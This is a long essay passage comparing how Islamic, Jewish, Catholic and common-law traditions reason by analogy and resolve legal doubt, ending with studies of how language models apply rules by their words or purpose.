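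The two arguments differ over whether the ratio is the harm itself or a feature that reliably goes with it. Jurists generally prefer the feature, because a ratio should be easy to recognise and not vary from person to person. Travellers may shorten their prayers because travel is tiring, but the ratio is travel, so a rich man on a comfortable journey may shorten his prayers while an exhausted porter working in his home town may not. The restaurant owner who bans dogs, rather than any animal that is annoying, has made the same choice.

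Islamic law on usury (*riba*) shows even more clearly how the choice of ratio affects the ruling. A well-known hadith names six goods: gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt. People may not exchange any of them for an unequal amount of the same good, or delay delivery. The hadith gives no reason for the ban. Nomani's *The Interpretative Debate of the Classical Islamic Jurists on Riba (Usury)* describes how the schools tried to supply one. Most Hanafis noticed that people sell all six by weight or by measure, and took that as the ratio. The Malikis and Shafi'is held that the ban covers gold and silver because they are currency, and the other four because they are food. One Hanbali opinion combined these ideas and applied the ban to food only if people weigh or measure it.

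All three ratios fit the six goods perfectly. They disagree about the next ones:

| Trading one unit for two of the same good | Hanafi: weighed or measured | Shafi'i: currency or food | Hanbali opinion: food must also be weighed or measured | Zahiri: the six named goods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Iron | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Eggs sold by number | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

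The last column covers the Zahiris, a school that rejected qiyas altogether. El-Tobgui's *L'Épistémologie du qiyas et du ta'lil* compares the arguments of Ibn Hazm, a leading Zahiri jurist of the eleventh century, with those of al-Basri, who defended analogy. Ibn Hazm thought that people who look for unstated reasons behind God's commands are inventing law. He argued that if God had wanted to forbid unequal trades in rice, the texts would have included rice, and that whatever the texts do not forbid is allowed. This approach avoids guessing at the reason behind a rule. But it also lets a trader exchange one sack of rice for two while forbidding the same trade in wheat, and most jurists found it hard to believe that the hadith meant that.

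### Three reasons to leave the switch alone

Rabbis who discussed electricity on the Sabbath had the opposite experience. They mostly agreed about what people should do and disagreed about why.

Each of the thirty-nine kinds of forbidden work has standard examples, and an act that resembles them in the right respect counts as a derivative of that kind. In the twelfth century, Maimonides ruled that heating iron to temper it is a derivative of kindling. This precedent made the incandescent bulb fairly easy to classify, because a glowing filament is also hot metal, but it did not help with the fan.

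Rabbi Yitzhak Schmelkes, who worked in Galicia in the nineteenth century, drew the comparison with perfumed cloth. Rashi, the leading medieval commentator on the Talmud, had explained the ban on scenting cloth by saying that it creates a new smell, and that creating something new is close to doing work. Schmelkes treated this explanation as the ratio and reasoned that a person who closes a circuit also creates something new, by putting current into a wire that had none. Auerbach objected to extending the ban at all. Another problem is that Schmelkes's ratio would cover too much. The Talmud lets people mix wine with honey and pepper on the Sabbath, which surely also creates something new.

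Schmelkes relied on a rabbinic prohibition, which is weaker than Karelitz's biblical ban on building but stronger than Auerbach's main ground, custom. The difference matters when someone has a pressing need for the device.

The grounds also matter when the technology changes, because a new case can reveal that people agreed on the old ones for different reasons. An LED lamp gives light without a glowing wire, so the precedent about hot iron no longer clearly applies. Karelitz's followers can give the same answer as before, because an LED needs a closed circuit too. Someone who objected to electric light only because it was kindling needs a new argument to object to LEDs.

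### Paradigm cases and gradual departures

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin saw a similar pattern of agreement in the 1970s, when they worked with an American national commission on the ethics of medical research, Jonsen as a member and Toulmin as a consultant. The commissioners had different religious and philosophical views, but they often agreed about particular kinds of experiment while disagreeing about the reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain of their judgments about cases than of the principles that are supposed to justify those judgments. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) they defended the methods of the Catholic casuists, who had flourished between about 1550 and 1650.

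A casuist in their account starts with a *paradigm case*, one so clear that hardly anyone disputes it. He then gradually changes the circumstances, such as who acted, what they knew, what they intended and what harm followed. After each change he asks whether the reason for the original judgment still holds. He answers confidently when a case is close to the paradigm and more tentatively as cases get further from it. Unlike a jurist using qiyas, he does not need to name one ratio at the start. He can learn which features matter by seeing which changes alter the judgment.

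One of their main historical examples is usury in Christian Europe. The paradigm case was a man who lends money to a neighbour in need and demands back more than he lent. The Church condemned this as profiting from someone's misfortune without working or taking any risk.

Suppose instead that the neighbour repays late, and the lender has to pay to borrow money in the meantime. Thomas Aquinas allowed compensation for such a loss, since it leaves the lender no better off than if he had never lent. A merchant who lends money he would otherwise have invested is slightly further from the paradigm. Aquinas did not allow him to charge for the lost profit, because the merchant did not yet have it. Many later writers did allow it, as opportunities for investment became more common.

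A partnership is even less like a loan. Someone who puts 100 ducats into another man's business and shares the losses may also share the profits, because he is taking a risk. By the early sixteenth century, theologians were debating the triple contract, which combined a partnership with insurance and the sale of an uncertain gain, each lawful on its own. An investor who expected to earn 12 ducats a year might give up 4 in return for his partner's promise to insure his capital, and 3 more to exchange his uncertain profit for a fixed payment. He would then receive 5 ducats a year with his 100 guaranteed, as if he had lent the money at 5 per cent.

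Johann Eck, a German theologian, defended the triple contract in a public debate at Bologna in 1515. Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships with guaranteed capital in 1586. Jonsen and Toulmin treat this history as a sensible adjustment to a commercial economy, in which many borrowers were merchants seeking capital rather than poor people in trouble. That seems fair for loans to merchants. But the example also shows a weakness of moving in small steps, because each case can resemble the one before it while the last has little in common with the paradigm of an honest partnership. A casuist should therefore compare the last case directly with the paradigms on both sides, as well as with the case before it.

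Common-law judges have built up rules in much the same way. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) New York's highest court held a manufacturer liable for injuring a woman who had never dealt with him, because he had sold a poison labelled as a harmless medicine. Later judges decided that a scaffold and a coffee urn were like the poison but a steam boiler was not. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) Judge Benjamin Cardozo added a car with a defective wheel, and described the rule as covering anything reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly. Nobody could have derived that rule from the 1852 decision alone, because a rule covering only poisons would have fitted it just as well.

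### Precedents as sets of factors

The philosopher John Horty described mathematically how far earlier decisions bind a later court. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) explains the simpler of his two versions, the *result model*, with examples from trade secret disputes.

The model represents a case as a set of *factors*, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. In the example, the plaintiff says that the defendant stole a secret. The factors favouring the plaintiff are that the plaintiff took security measures and that the defendant obtained the secret by deception. The factors favouring the defendant are that people could work out the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering) and that the plaintiff had voluntarily told outsiders.

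Write $X^P$ for the factors in case $X$ that favour the plaintiff and $X^D$ for those that favour the defendant. If a court has decided $X$ for the plaintiff, then a new case $Y$ must also go to the plaintiff whenever

$$X^P \subseteq Y^P \quad \text{and} \quad Y^D \subseteq X^D.$$

In words, the new plaintiff has at least every point in her favour that the old plaintiff had, and the new defendant has no points beyond those the old defendant had. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, "with even stronger reason". The same rule applies to defendants, with the letters swapped. A collection of decided cases is *consistent* if none of its decisions breaks the rule.

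Suppose that a court has decided only case A, and two new cases arrive:

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Security measures | Reverse engineering, told outsiders | Court decided for the plaintiff |
| B | Security measures, deception | Reverse engineering | Must go to the plaintiff |
| C | Deception | Reverse engineering | Open |

The plaintiff in case B took the same security measures as the plaintiff in A, and can also point to the deception. The defendant has one fewer argument than in A. So if the plaintiff in A won, the plaintiff in B must win too. In case C, the plaintiff took no security measures. The deception may make up for that, but nothing in A shows whether it does, so the court may decide either way without contradicting itself.

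One decision can settle many cases. Four factors make 16 possible combinations, and decision A fixes the result in the eight that include security measures, one of which is A itself. In the previous section's park example, a learner who gave equal weight to every rule that fitted the ten decisions could infer nothing from them about an eleventh case. One decision settles more cases in the result model because everyone is assumed to know already which side each factor favours.

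An open case becomes a precedent once a court decides it. If the court decides C for the defendant, later courts must also decide for the defendant in a case that differs only in that the plaintiff had told outsiders as well. The judge in C has a real choice, as Hart thought, but that choice restricts later judges.

Horty's other version, the *reason model*, also takes account of the ground a court gave for its decision, so a precedent can settle cases that its result alone would leave open. Suppose the plaintiff in B won, and the court's stated reason was the deception alone. The court has then held that deception outweighs the possibility of reverse engineering. Case C has exactly those two factors, so the plaintiff must win it. Under the result model, C would still be open, because the plaintiff in B also had security measures in their favor.

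Both versions assume that the earlier decisions are consistent, so they can never require a new case to go to both sides. Suppose decision $X$ for the plaintiff and decision $Z$ for the defendant both controlled a new case $Y$. Then $X^P \subseteq Y^P \subseteq Z^P$ and $Z^D \subseteq Y^D \subseteq X^D$, so $Z$ should have gone to the plaintiff. Real courts, however, do make inconsistent decisions. If a court had decided B for the defendant, a later case with all four factors would have to go to the plaintiff because of A and to the defendant because of B. Di Florio and colleagues extend the model to handle such conflicts by recording when each court decided and which courts bind which others.

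### Pascal's objection

Critics of all these methods have long complained that a skilled reasoner can find an analogy for any result he likes. The classic statement of this complaint is the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) by Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and philosopher. Pascal wrote them to defend his friends in the Jansenist movement, a strict group within French Catholicism, against the Jesuits. In several letters, a naive narrator visits a friendly Jesuit, who proudly shows him how modern casuists have made sins permissible.

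Pascal ridiculed casuists who held that a gentleman challenged to a duel may not fight one, but may walk in the field named in the challenge and defend himself if attacked there. He also ridiculed the *mohatra* contract, in which a man who needs money buys cloth on credit for 120 crowns and immediately sells it back to the same merchant for 100 in cash. Buying and selling cloth is lawful, but the man now owes 20 crowns more than he received. The word *mohatra* comes from Arabic, and the technique also came from the Arabic-speaking world. Nomani observes that most devices for avoiding riba split a loan into two or more sales that are innocent on their own, and that many classical jurists permitted these devices, though many Malikis and Hanbalis did not.

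Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal exposed an abuse of casuistry, not a fault in the method. He chose the laxest opinions he could find, and many casuists rejected them too. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five lax propositions, taken mostly from casuists, and Catholic moralists carried on reasoning from cases. This is a reasonable defence of the profession, but it doesn't much help an outsider tell the argument for the mohatra contract from the argument for an honest partnership, because the two look just alike.

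One useful test is to ask what would remain of the original rule if everyone used the new analogy. Any loan at interest can be turned into two sales of cloth. If that made the loan lawful, anyone could avoid the ban on usury. Some Muslim jurists similarly required that a ratio used in qiyas not cancel the ruling from which they derived it. The test rules out the mohatra contract and the walk in the field, but not a bad analogy that leaves most of the rule intact.

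Horty's model supports a more precise reply. Once people agree on the factors and which side each favours, even a clever lawyer cannot win case B for the defendant by analogy. He can argue freely only about cases like C.

His remaining option is to describe the case differently. He can claim that what happened in B was hard bargaining, not deception, but the plaintiff would still have her security measures and he would still lose. Or he can point to something absent from A, such as the secret's importance to public health, and argue that it should count as a new factor for the defendant. If the court agrees, A no longer controls the case. Courts cannot refuse to hear such arguments, because some of them are right. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) note in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* that nobody can list all the relevant factors in advance,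 since new cases can bring new ones. But a judge can ask the lawyer whether he would accept the same factor in a case where it hurt his client.

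## What have casuists and judges done when doubt remained?

Reasoning by analogy sometimes ends with two answers that look equally good, and the person who asked still has to act. Most traditions have further rules for this situation, which leave the question open but specify what to do in the meantime, or whether judges may decline to rule.

### A calf wrapped in palm fibre

The Bible consecrates every firstborn male calf, "that which opens the womb". The owner had to give it to a priest, and nobody could shear it or put it to work. Rava, a rabbi in fourth-century Babylonia, asked about births that this phrase does not clearly cover. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, one case is that somebody wraps the calf in palm fibre while it is still inside the cow, so that it comes out without touching the opening of the womb. In another, someone presses two cows together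 and a calf passes out of one womb and into the other. The Talmud records no answer to either question.

A farmer who owns the wrapped calf needs to know whether he may use it and whether the priest can take it. The rabbis had a separate rule for each question.

The rabbinic rule for cases of doubt began as advice on what to do when experts disagree. Posen Library's *Tosefta on Biblical and Rabbinic Law* translates an early version from the Tosefta, a companion to the Mishnah. If one sage forbids something and another permits it, the questioner should ask a third, and if there is no third, he should follow the stricter view. Rabbi Joshua ben Korha said people should follow the stricter view in biblical law and the more lenient view in rules made by the rabbis. In the Talmud's version, quoted in Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Zayin, Part 2*, the questioner should first follow the sage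 who is older and more learned, if there is one. The Talmud also records a later ruling in favour of Joshua's distinction.

JTS's *Babylonian Talmud, Betza 3a* illustrates the distinction with an egg laid on the Sabbath, which nobody may use that day. If it gets mixed up with permitted eggs, a biblical ban forbids all of them, but a rabbinic ban lets people use any of them. People may risk breaking a human rule but not a divine one. By the same reasoning, someone who cannot choose between Karelitz and Auerbach on the electric fan must leave it off, because the ban is biblical if Karelitz is right.

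The law of the firstborn is biblical too, so the farmer may not work his calf. But the priest is claiming property, and in property cases the claimant bears the burden of proof. According to Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 46a*, the rabbis called this the great principle of money law, and applied it even when the claimant was certain and the other side could only say "perhaps". The priest cannot prove that the calf is a firstborn, so the farmer keeps it. Maimonides ruled that the owner of a doubtful firstborn may eat it himself, but only after it develops a blemish that would disqualify it as a sacrifice.

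These rulings contradict each other if they are read as findings about the calf. If it is a firstborn, it belongs to the priest, and if it isn't, the farmer may plough with it. In Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 6b*, the rabbi Rabba explains why the restrictions apply even though the priest gets nothing. A firstborn becomes holy at birth without anyone consecrating it, so the doubt is about the animal itself and remains no matter who owns it.

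The contradiction matters less if the rules only prescribe how to act, as Gabbay and Koppel (2011) argue in *Uncertainty Rules in Talmudic Reasoning*. They think this holds for doubts about the law as well as the facts. In one of their examples, nobody can tell which of three pieces of meat is not kosher. Since most of the pieces are kosher, the Talmud treats each one as kosher. The medieval commentator Rabbi Asher concluded that one person may eat all three together, although he is then certain to eat the forbidden one. Once a rule has settled how to treat each piece, people can rely on that decision later, even where reexamining the facts would give a different result.

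A second-century rabbi, Sumakhos, preferred to divide property when its ownership was in doubt. Suppose an ox with no history of goring kills a cow, and a dead newborn calf worth 40 coins is found beside her. Nobody knows whether the calf was born before the attack, in which case the ox did not cause its death. The owner of such an ox pays half the damage it does, so he owes either 20 coins for the calf or nothing. Sumakhos would make him pay 10, while the other rabbis would put the burden of proof on the cow's owner and make him pay nothing. Dividing the sum is certain to give the wrong amount, but it limits the error to 10 coins, whereas the other rabbis' ruling is either exactly right or deprives the cow's owner of the full 20.

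The money rule can override strictness in biblical law. Biblical law requires a father to pay a priest five silver coins to redeem a firstborn son. But if his wife has given birth to a boy and a girl and nobody knows which came first, he pays nothing. Steinsaltz Center's *Bekhorot 48a-b* gives the medieval commentator Rashi's explanation that the priest is claiming money and cannot prove his case.

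### Two doubts at once

Jewish law uses these defaults only when other methods haven't resolved the doubt. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Safek Sefeika (I)* lists those methods, which include following the majority and presuming that a thing remains in its last known state. If someone finds meat in the street of a town with nine kosher butchers and one non-kosher butcher, the meat is kosher because most of the butchers are, and no doubt remains. Taragin's *Resolving a Safek that can be Further Clarified* discusses whether people may use such methods when they could still check the facts.

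The rule of *double doubt* also comes before the defaults. According to *Resolving Uncertainty* (Koppel 2003), if something is forbidden only when two conditions both hold, and each is in doubt, people may treat it as permitted. Only one of the four possible combinations of the two conditions makes it forbidden.

Suppose the farmer bought his cow from a non-Jew and doesn't know whether she had calved before. That doubt alone would require him to treat her next calf strictly, as a possible firstborn. If somebody also wrapped the calf in palm fibre, it is consecrated only if it is her first and a wrapped calf also counts as opening the womb. A lenient rabbi could argue that this is a double doubt and let the farmer plough with the calf.

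Koppel describes two explanations of why a second doubt should favour leniency. One is that the first doubt reduces a biblical ban to a rabbinic one, and people may be lenient about a doubtful rabbinic ban. The other is that a double doubt is a kind of majority, since three of the four possibilities permit the act. The explanations can lead to different rulings. Koppel imagines an object that comes in three colours and three sizes, and is forbidden only if it has one of two particular colours and one of two particular sizes. Only four of the nine combinations are forbidden, so someone who counts combinations permits the object. But someone who takes the questions separately forbids it, because two of the three colours meet the first condition for the ban and two of the three sizes meet the second.

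Counting also depends on how the possibilities are divided. The Talmud's example is a husband who accuses his new wife of infidelity because she was not a virgin when they married. The accusation succeeds only if she had sex after the betrothal and consented to it, which is one possibility in four. Gabbay and Koppel point out that an opponent could describe the same case as "infidelity or no infidelity", which leaves one possibility on each side. Medieval commentators knew this and treated the accepted divisions as rabbinic stipulations. They also required that each condition be as likely to hold as not, and that settling one not settle the other. Later authorities refused to combine doubts about matters that were too different. The farmer's doubts may fail that test, because one concerns the cow's history and the other the meaning of a verse.

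### Letting the question stand

The Talmud's discussion of the calf ends with the word *teiku*, usually understood as "let it stand". In *Teyku*, Jacobs (1981) counted more than 300 uses of it in the Babylonian Talmud and none in the Palestinian one. The problems that end this way are always problems of definition. A rabbi proposes two definitions so evenly balanced that reasoning cannot decide between them, and the others look for an earlier authority who settled the matter. If they find none, they leave the question open. Jacobs cites an estimate of more than 1,200 such problems, so roughly a quarter remained unsolved.

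On Jacobs's account, teiku means that the two sides are so equal that further argument would not help, not merely that no one has found the answer. He also thinks that the problems were partly contrived and that editors reshaped many of the debates. This probably explains another of Rava's questions, in which a weasel swallows the fetus, carries it out of the womb, brings it back and vomits it up inside. Such cases helped separate features that normally go together. An ordinary calf both leaves the womb and touches its walls on the way out, so only a strange case forces people to decide which of these makes it holy.

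A popular tradition, which OzTorah's *Too hard questions* repeats, treats teiku as an abbreviation meaning that the prophet Elijah will one day resolve the difficulties. But Koppel reports a remark from Rabbi Elchonon Wasserman that people could believe Elijah if he announced that the meat in the street came from the non-kosher butcher, but should ignore him if he sided with the minority of a court on a point of law. Knowledge can settle a doubt of fact, but a doubt of law needs somebody with authority to decide it, and prophecy does not give Elijah that authority. OzTorah replies that Elijah was also a sage.

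The Talmud records the question of the wrapped calf as undecided. Maimonides classed the calf as a doubtful firstborn and applied the usual rules for such animals, so a farmer who had to act could still find out what to do.

### Chocolate on a fast day

Catholic moral theologians argued for centuries about how much doubt frees a person from a law. One case arose when chocolate arrived from Mexico. The Church already allowed adults one full meal on fast days, and drinks did not count. Cardinal Francesco Maria Brancaccio argued in 1664 that chocolate was a drink and did not break the fast. Others objected that a thick, sweet cup of it feeds a person much as a meal does.

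Theologians called the view that a person may do something "the opinion for liberty" and the view that they may not "the opinion for the law". An opinion was *probable* if it deserved the assent of prudent people because of the arguments for it or the authority of those who held it. Two opposite opinions could both be probable. The five main systems differed over how strong the opinion for liberty had to be for a person to act on it. The table shows whether a woman may drink her chocolate under each system, depending on how strong the case for permitting it is.

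| System | The opinion for liberty must be | Case for chocolate is stronger | About equal | Weaker but solid | Flimsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism | Certain, or nearly so | No | No | No | No |
| Probabiliorism | More probable than the opposite | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equiprobabilism | About as probable as the opposite | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Probabilism | Solidly probable, even if the opposite is more so | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
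| Laxism | Barely probable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at Salamanca, first formulated probabilism in 1577. Its defenders argued that a law binds people only when the lawgiver has made it sufficiently known, which he hasn't if serious experts dispute whether it applies. Probabiliorists replied that someone who honestly wants to obey will follow the better-supported opinion. Tutiorists thought that nobody should risk sin for convenience. But some theologian had taken the strict side on almost every question, so a consistent tutiorist could hardly do anything without first proving it permissible.

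Probabilism had the opposite problem. Some probabilists thought that a single serious author could make an opinion probable, so one dissenting book could release everyone from a law. This view led easily to laxism, a weakness Pascal exploited in his attack on the casuists.

The popes condemned both extremes and left open the systems in between. Alexander VII condemned lists of lax propositions in 1665 and 1666. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned another, which included the claim that a person always acts prudently in relying on a probability, however slight. In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the strict claim that nobody may follow even the most probable of probable opinions.

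Equiprobabilists, whose best-known defender was Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century, added a rule that depends on what is in doubt. If the woman doubts whether the fast ever covered chocolate, her liberty came first and she may drink it. If she knows that it did, but has heard an equally credible report that the bishop has abolished the fast, the law came first and she may not. The equiprobabilists took this rule from a maxim of property law, that in doubt the possessor is in the better position, and it works like the rule that let the farmer keep his calf.

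A later proposal, compensationism, made the answer depend on her reasons as well. The more probable and serious the law, the better the reason she needs to risk breaking it. If her doctor had recommended chocolate, she would have a better case than if she only liked the taste.

The Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law has rules for several of these situations. Under canon 17, readers must take a law's words in their proper meaning, in text and context. If the meaning remains doubtful, they should look at parallel passages, the law's purpose and circumstances, and the mind of the legislator. Under canon 18, they must read a law narrowly if it sets a penalty, restricts the free exercise of rights or makes an exception to another law. If doubt about the law still remains, the law does not bind under canon 14. When the doubt is about a fact, a bishop can usually grant a dispensation. Canon 19 applies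 to non-penal cases that no law or custom covers. The person deciding such a case should use laws on similar matters, general principles applied with fairness, the practice of the Roman Curia (the Church's central administration) and the common opinion of scholars.

Canon 14 is lenient only in doubts about laws that the Church itself made. The rabbis were also lenient in doubts about rules that people had made, so the canon is less opposed to their strictness than it may look.

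### Saying "I do not know"

Muslim scholars praised colleagues who declined to answer. According to one much-repeated report, Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, was asked 48 questions and answered 32 of them with "I do not know". Several early authorities are said to have called those words half of knowledge. Most of these stories are about scholars who gave opinions on request. They were freer to decline than a judge with two litigants in front of him.

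Jurists also developed *tawaqquf*, the suspension of judgment, for a scholar who finds the evidence on both sides equal. In *al-Mustasfa*, his early twelfth-century work on legal theory, al-Ghazali reported that jurists' advice depended partly on whether they thought such questions had only one correct answer. Those who did blamed the tie on the scholar's limited ability. They told him to suspend judgment, take the cautious course, or follow another scholar who had found a reason to prefer one side. Among those who thought every competent scholar's answer was correct, some told him to suspend judgment, while al-Baqillani held that he could choose either answer.

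Suspending judgment does not tell an ordinary person what to do, so Hanafi jurists sometimes had people act on both possible answers. Because of the hadith about cats, Muslims may wash for prayer with water that a cat has drunk from, but they may not use a dog's leftover water. The Hanafis classed a donkey's leftover water as doubtful, because a donkey lives around the house but doesn't get into everything as a cat does, and because reports conflict about whether people may eat its meat. Someone who has no other water washes with it and also cleans himself with dust. One of the two must be valid, so his prayer counts.

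Doing both is a good solution when it takes little effort and neither act could be wrong in itself. It would not help the farmer, who cannot both plough with the calf and leave it alone.

### Judges who may not decline

A modern judge normally has to decide the case. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804, a judge who refuses to judge because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may be prosecuted for denial of justice. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide cases. This duty to settle the dispute without legislating for anyone else is close to the limited discretion Hart later described.

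Unlike the French article, Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code of 1907 sets out how to fill a gap. A judge who finds no applicable provision in the code turns to customary law and, if there is none, decides by the rule he would make as a legislator. He must also take account of established scholarship and case law. Thinking like a legislator is useful because a legislator has to imagine the other cases a rule would govern, which makes it harder for the judge to favour a sympathetic party and present the result as law.

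When the law is unclear, judges who must decide a case can often apply a default rule about which side loses instead of inventing an answer. Under the American rule of *lenity*, a court resolves an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had transported a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The statute covered stolen motor vehicles, including any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Justice Holmes accepted that "vehicle" can cover an aircraft, but thought that in everyday speech it brings to mind something that moves on land. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because people should have fair warning of what the law will punish.

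A default such as lenity only helps if people can agree that they are in doubt. Judges dispute how much doubt is enough to trigger it, much as the theologians did with their own defaults. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court considered whether a drug dealer "carries" a gun that he keeps in the locked glove compartment of his truck. Five justices decided that he does, and wrote that lenity applies only to a "grievous ambiguity". The other four found the word ambiguous enough to favour the defendant.

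### Who pays for a mistake

Lenity makes sense because a wrong conviction harms the defendant much more than a wrong acquittal harms the public, and because the legislature can rewrite the statute. Classical Muslim jurists had a similar maxim, that doubt averts the fixed punishments for crimes such as theft and unlawful sex. Many counted disagreement between legal schools as a doubt. For example, the Hanafis allow an adult woman to marry without her guardian's consent, while most other jurists consider such a marriage void. Because of this disagreement, even a judge who considers the marriage void will normally not punish the couple for unlawful sex.

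The same concern limited probabilism. Innocent XI condemned the proposition that a priest conferring a sacrament may rely on a merely probable opinion about what makes it valid when a safer one is available. He also condemned the proposition that a judge may follow the less probable opinion. The woman with her chocolate risks only her own sin, but a priest who baptises a child by a doubtful method risks the child's baptism, and a judge who follows the weaker opinion may take property from the person entitled to it.

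High stakes can therefore make a default stricter, but they can also reverse it. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, the Mishnah requires people to dig even when they don't know whether anyone is underneath or still alive. Clearing rubble is normally forbidden on the Sabbath, and because the Sabbath laws are biblical, the usual rule for doubts would seem to require people to wait. But any doubt about danger to life overrides the Sabbath. Two doubts do not weaken this duty, even though a double doubt would normally weaken a prohibition.

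Strictness is therefore not always the cautious choice. A strict ruling on the eggs means somebody misses a meal, but in the case of the collapsed building it could mean somebody dies. The farmer lost little by leaving the calf alone but would have lost the animal by giving it to the priest, which is probably one reason the rabbis separated the two questions.

### Asking a higher authority

If somebody else has authority to settle a question, the best response to doubt may be to ask them. When two sages disagreed, the Tosefta advised consulting a third before taking the stricter view. It also told people who had received one sage's ruling not to seek another, which stopped them from asking around until they got the answer they wanted.

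France tried a much broader form of referral before the Civil Code. A law of August 1790, similar to Bentham's proposal, required judges to refer to the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting. This delayed cases and let politicians influence disputes that had already begun. Article 4 of the Code required judges to decide for themselves.

Referral between courts has worked better. American federal courts often have to apply state law, and when it is unclear they can predict what the state's highest court would hold. Most states also let them ask that court directly, through a certified question. In one case, shareholders of a Florida company sued investors who had allegedly traded on a tip from its president. A federal appeals court in New York made a reasonable prediction, based on similar cases, that Florida law would make the investors liable. In *Lehman Brothers v.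 Schein* (1974), the US Supreme Court told the appeals court to consider asking the Florida Supreme Court. The appeals court did so, and in 1975 the Florida court answered that the investors were not liable.

Asking takes time, so courts need a way to decide when a doubt is serious enough to ask about. In the European Union, a national court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer unclear questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. The Court held in *CILFIT* (1982) that such a court need not refer a question when the correct answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. The national judges must first be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to courts in other member states.

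In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which has no court above it, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court found that such acts would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether they would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and it passed on the president's casting vote.

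Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who voted against it, objected that the Court had in effect declared a *non liquet* and should not have done so. One answer is that an advisory opinion has no parties waiting for a judgment, so the usual reason for making judges decide is weaker. But declining to decide was not entirely neutral. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Court's predecessor had said that restrictions on states' independence cannot be presumed. A government that relies on that principle can treat an undecided question as permission. Other states can reply that the general rules protecting civilians already apply to any weapon, so no special ban is needed. Many governments later tried to settle the matter with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017. It bans any use of nuclear weapons, but it binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

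## Do models follow a rule's words or its purpose?

Fuller's sleeping passenger broke the words of the railway rule without defeating its purpose, and the man with the blanket did the reverse. Psychologists have built experiments from pairs like these, and researchers have since put similar cases to language models. The models took account of a rule's purpose when asked whether a person had broken it, but were very rigid about exceptions when told to apply a rule themselves.

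### An early test on the park rule

In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, about each of 25 objects 100 times. They compared its answers with those of the 2,835 people surveyed in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*. When they asked directly whether an object was a vehicle, the model said yes too often. Asking it to define "vehicle" first made its answers worse. Its answers came close to people's only when they asked how many respondents had said yes and offered it seven replies, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all".

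Engel and McAdams then gave the model one of six reasons for the park ban: noise and fumes, accidents, lack of space, damage to the grass, crowding by outsiders, or ugliness. The reason made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's average estimate of how many people would apply the ban to an automobile was 78 when the reason was accidents and 82 when it was space. The estimate for a pogo stick varied more, from 36 for noise to 50 for accidents, but no difference between two reasons for the same object was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Engel and McAdams added that significance means little here, since anyone can make a tiny difference significant by asking the model another 50,000 times. The difference matters only if it is large enough to affect a legal decision.

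They concluded that GPT showed little tendency to reason from purpose. However, their prompt left most of that reasoning to the model, which had to work out whether a wheelchair makes a park more crowded or less beautiful. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) later questioned the general method as well, finding models too unstable for courts to rely on for ordinary meaning, although *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the best models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones.

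### Guide dogs and parrots

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models*, told their models much more. They first posted the study in March 2025 and added newer models in a revision of August 2026. Their method comes from an earlier experiment on people, which used vignettes, or very short stories. Each vignette gives a rule and its purpose, then describes what somebody did. The four rules ban dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and the shooting of wild animals. The restaurant's rule is meant to prevent interruptions by unruly pets, and its four cases are:

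| | Breaks the words | Keeps to the words |
|---|---|---|
| **Defeats the purpose** | Joe brings his unruly dog | Bill brings his naughty monkey |
| **Respects the purpose** | Derek, who is blind, brings his well-trained guide dog | Steve has a dinner meeting with colleagues |

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person broke the rule. The final sample had 115 people, and Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro 240 times each. Half the runs used the published vignettes, and half used matching new ones, such as one with a squawking parrot instead of the monkey. The models' training data ended between August 2023 and May 2024, before the new vignettes existed.

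People disagree with each other about such cases, and how much a model disagrees with itself depends partly on its sampling temperature. Nunes and colleagues therefore tried ten temperatures for each model. At each one they calculated the standard deviation $s_c$ of the model's ratings for each of the 32 vignettes, and chose the temperature $T$ that minimised the average squared difference from the human figures:

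$$E(T)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{c=1}^{32}\left(s_c^{\text{model}}(T)-s_c^{\text{people}}\right)^2$$

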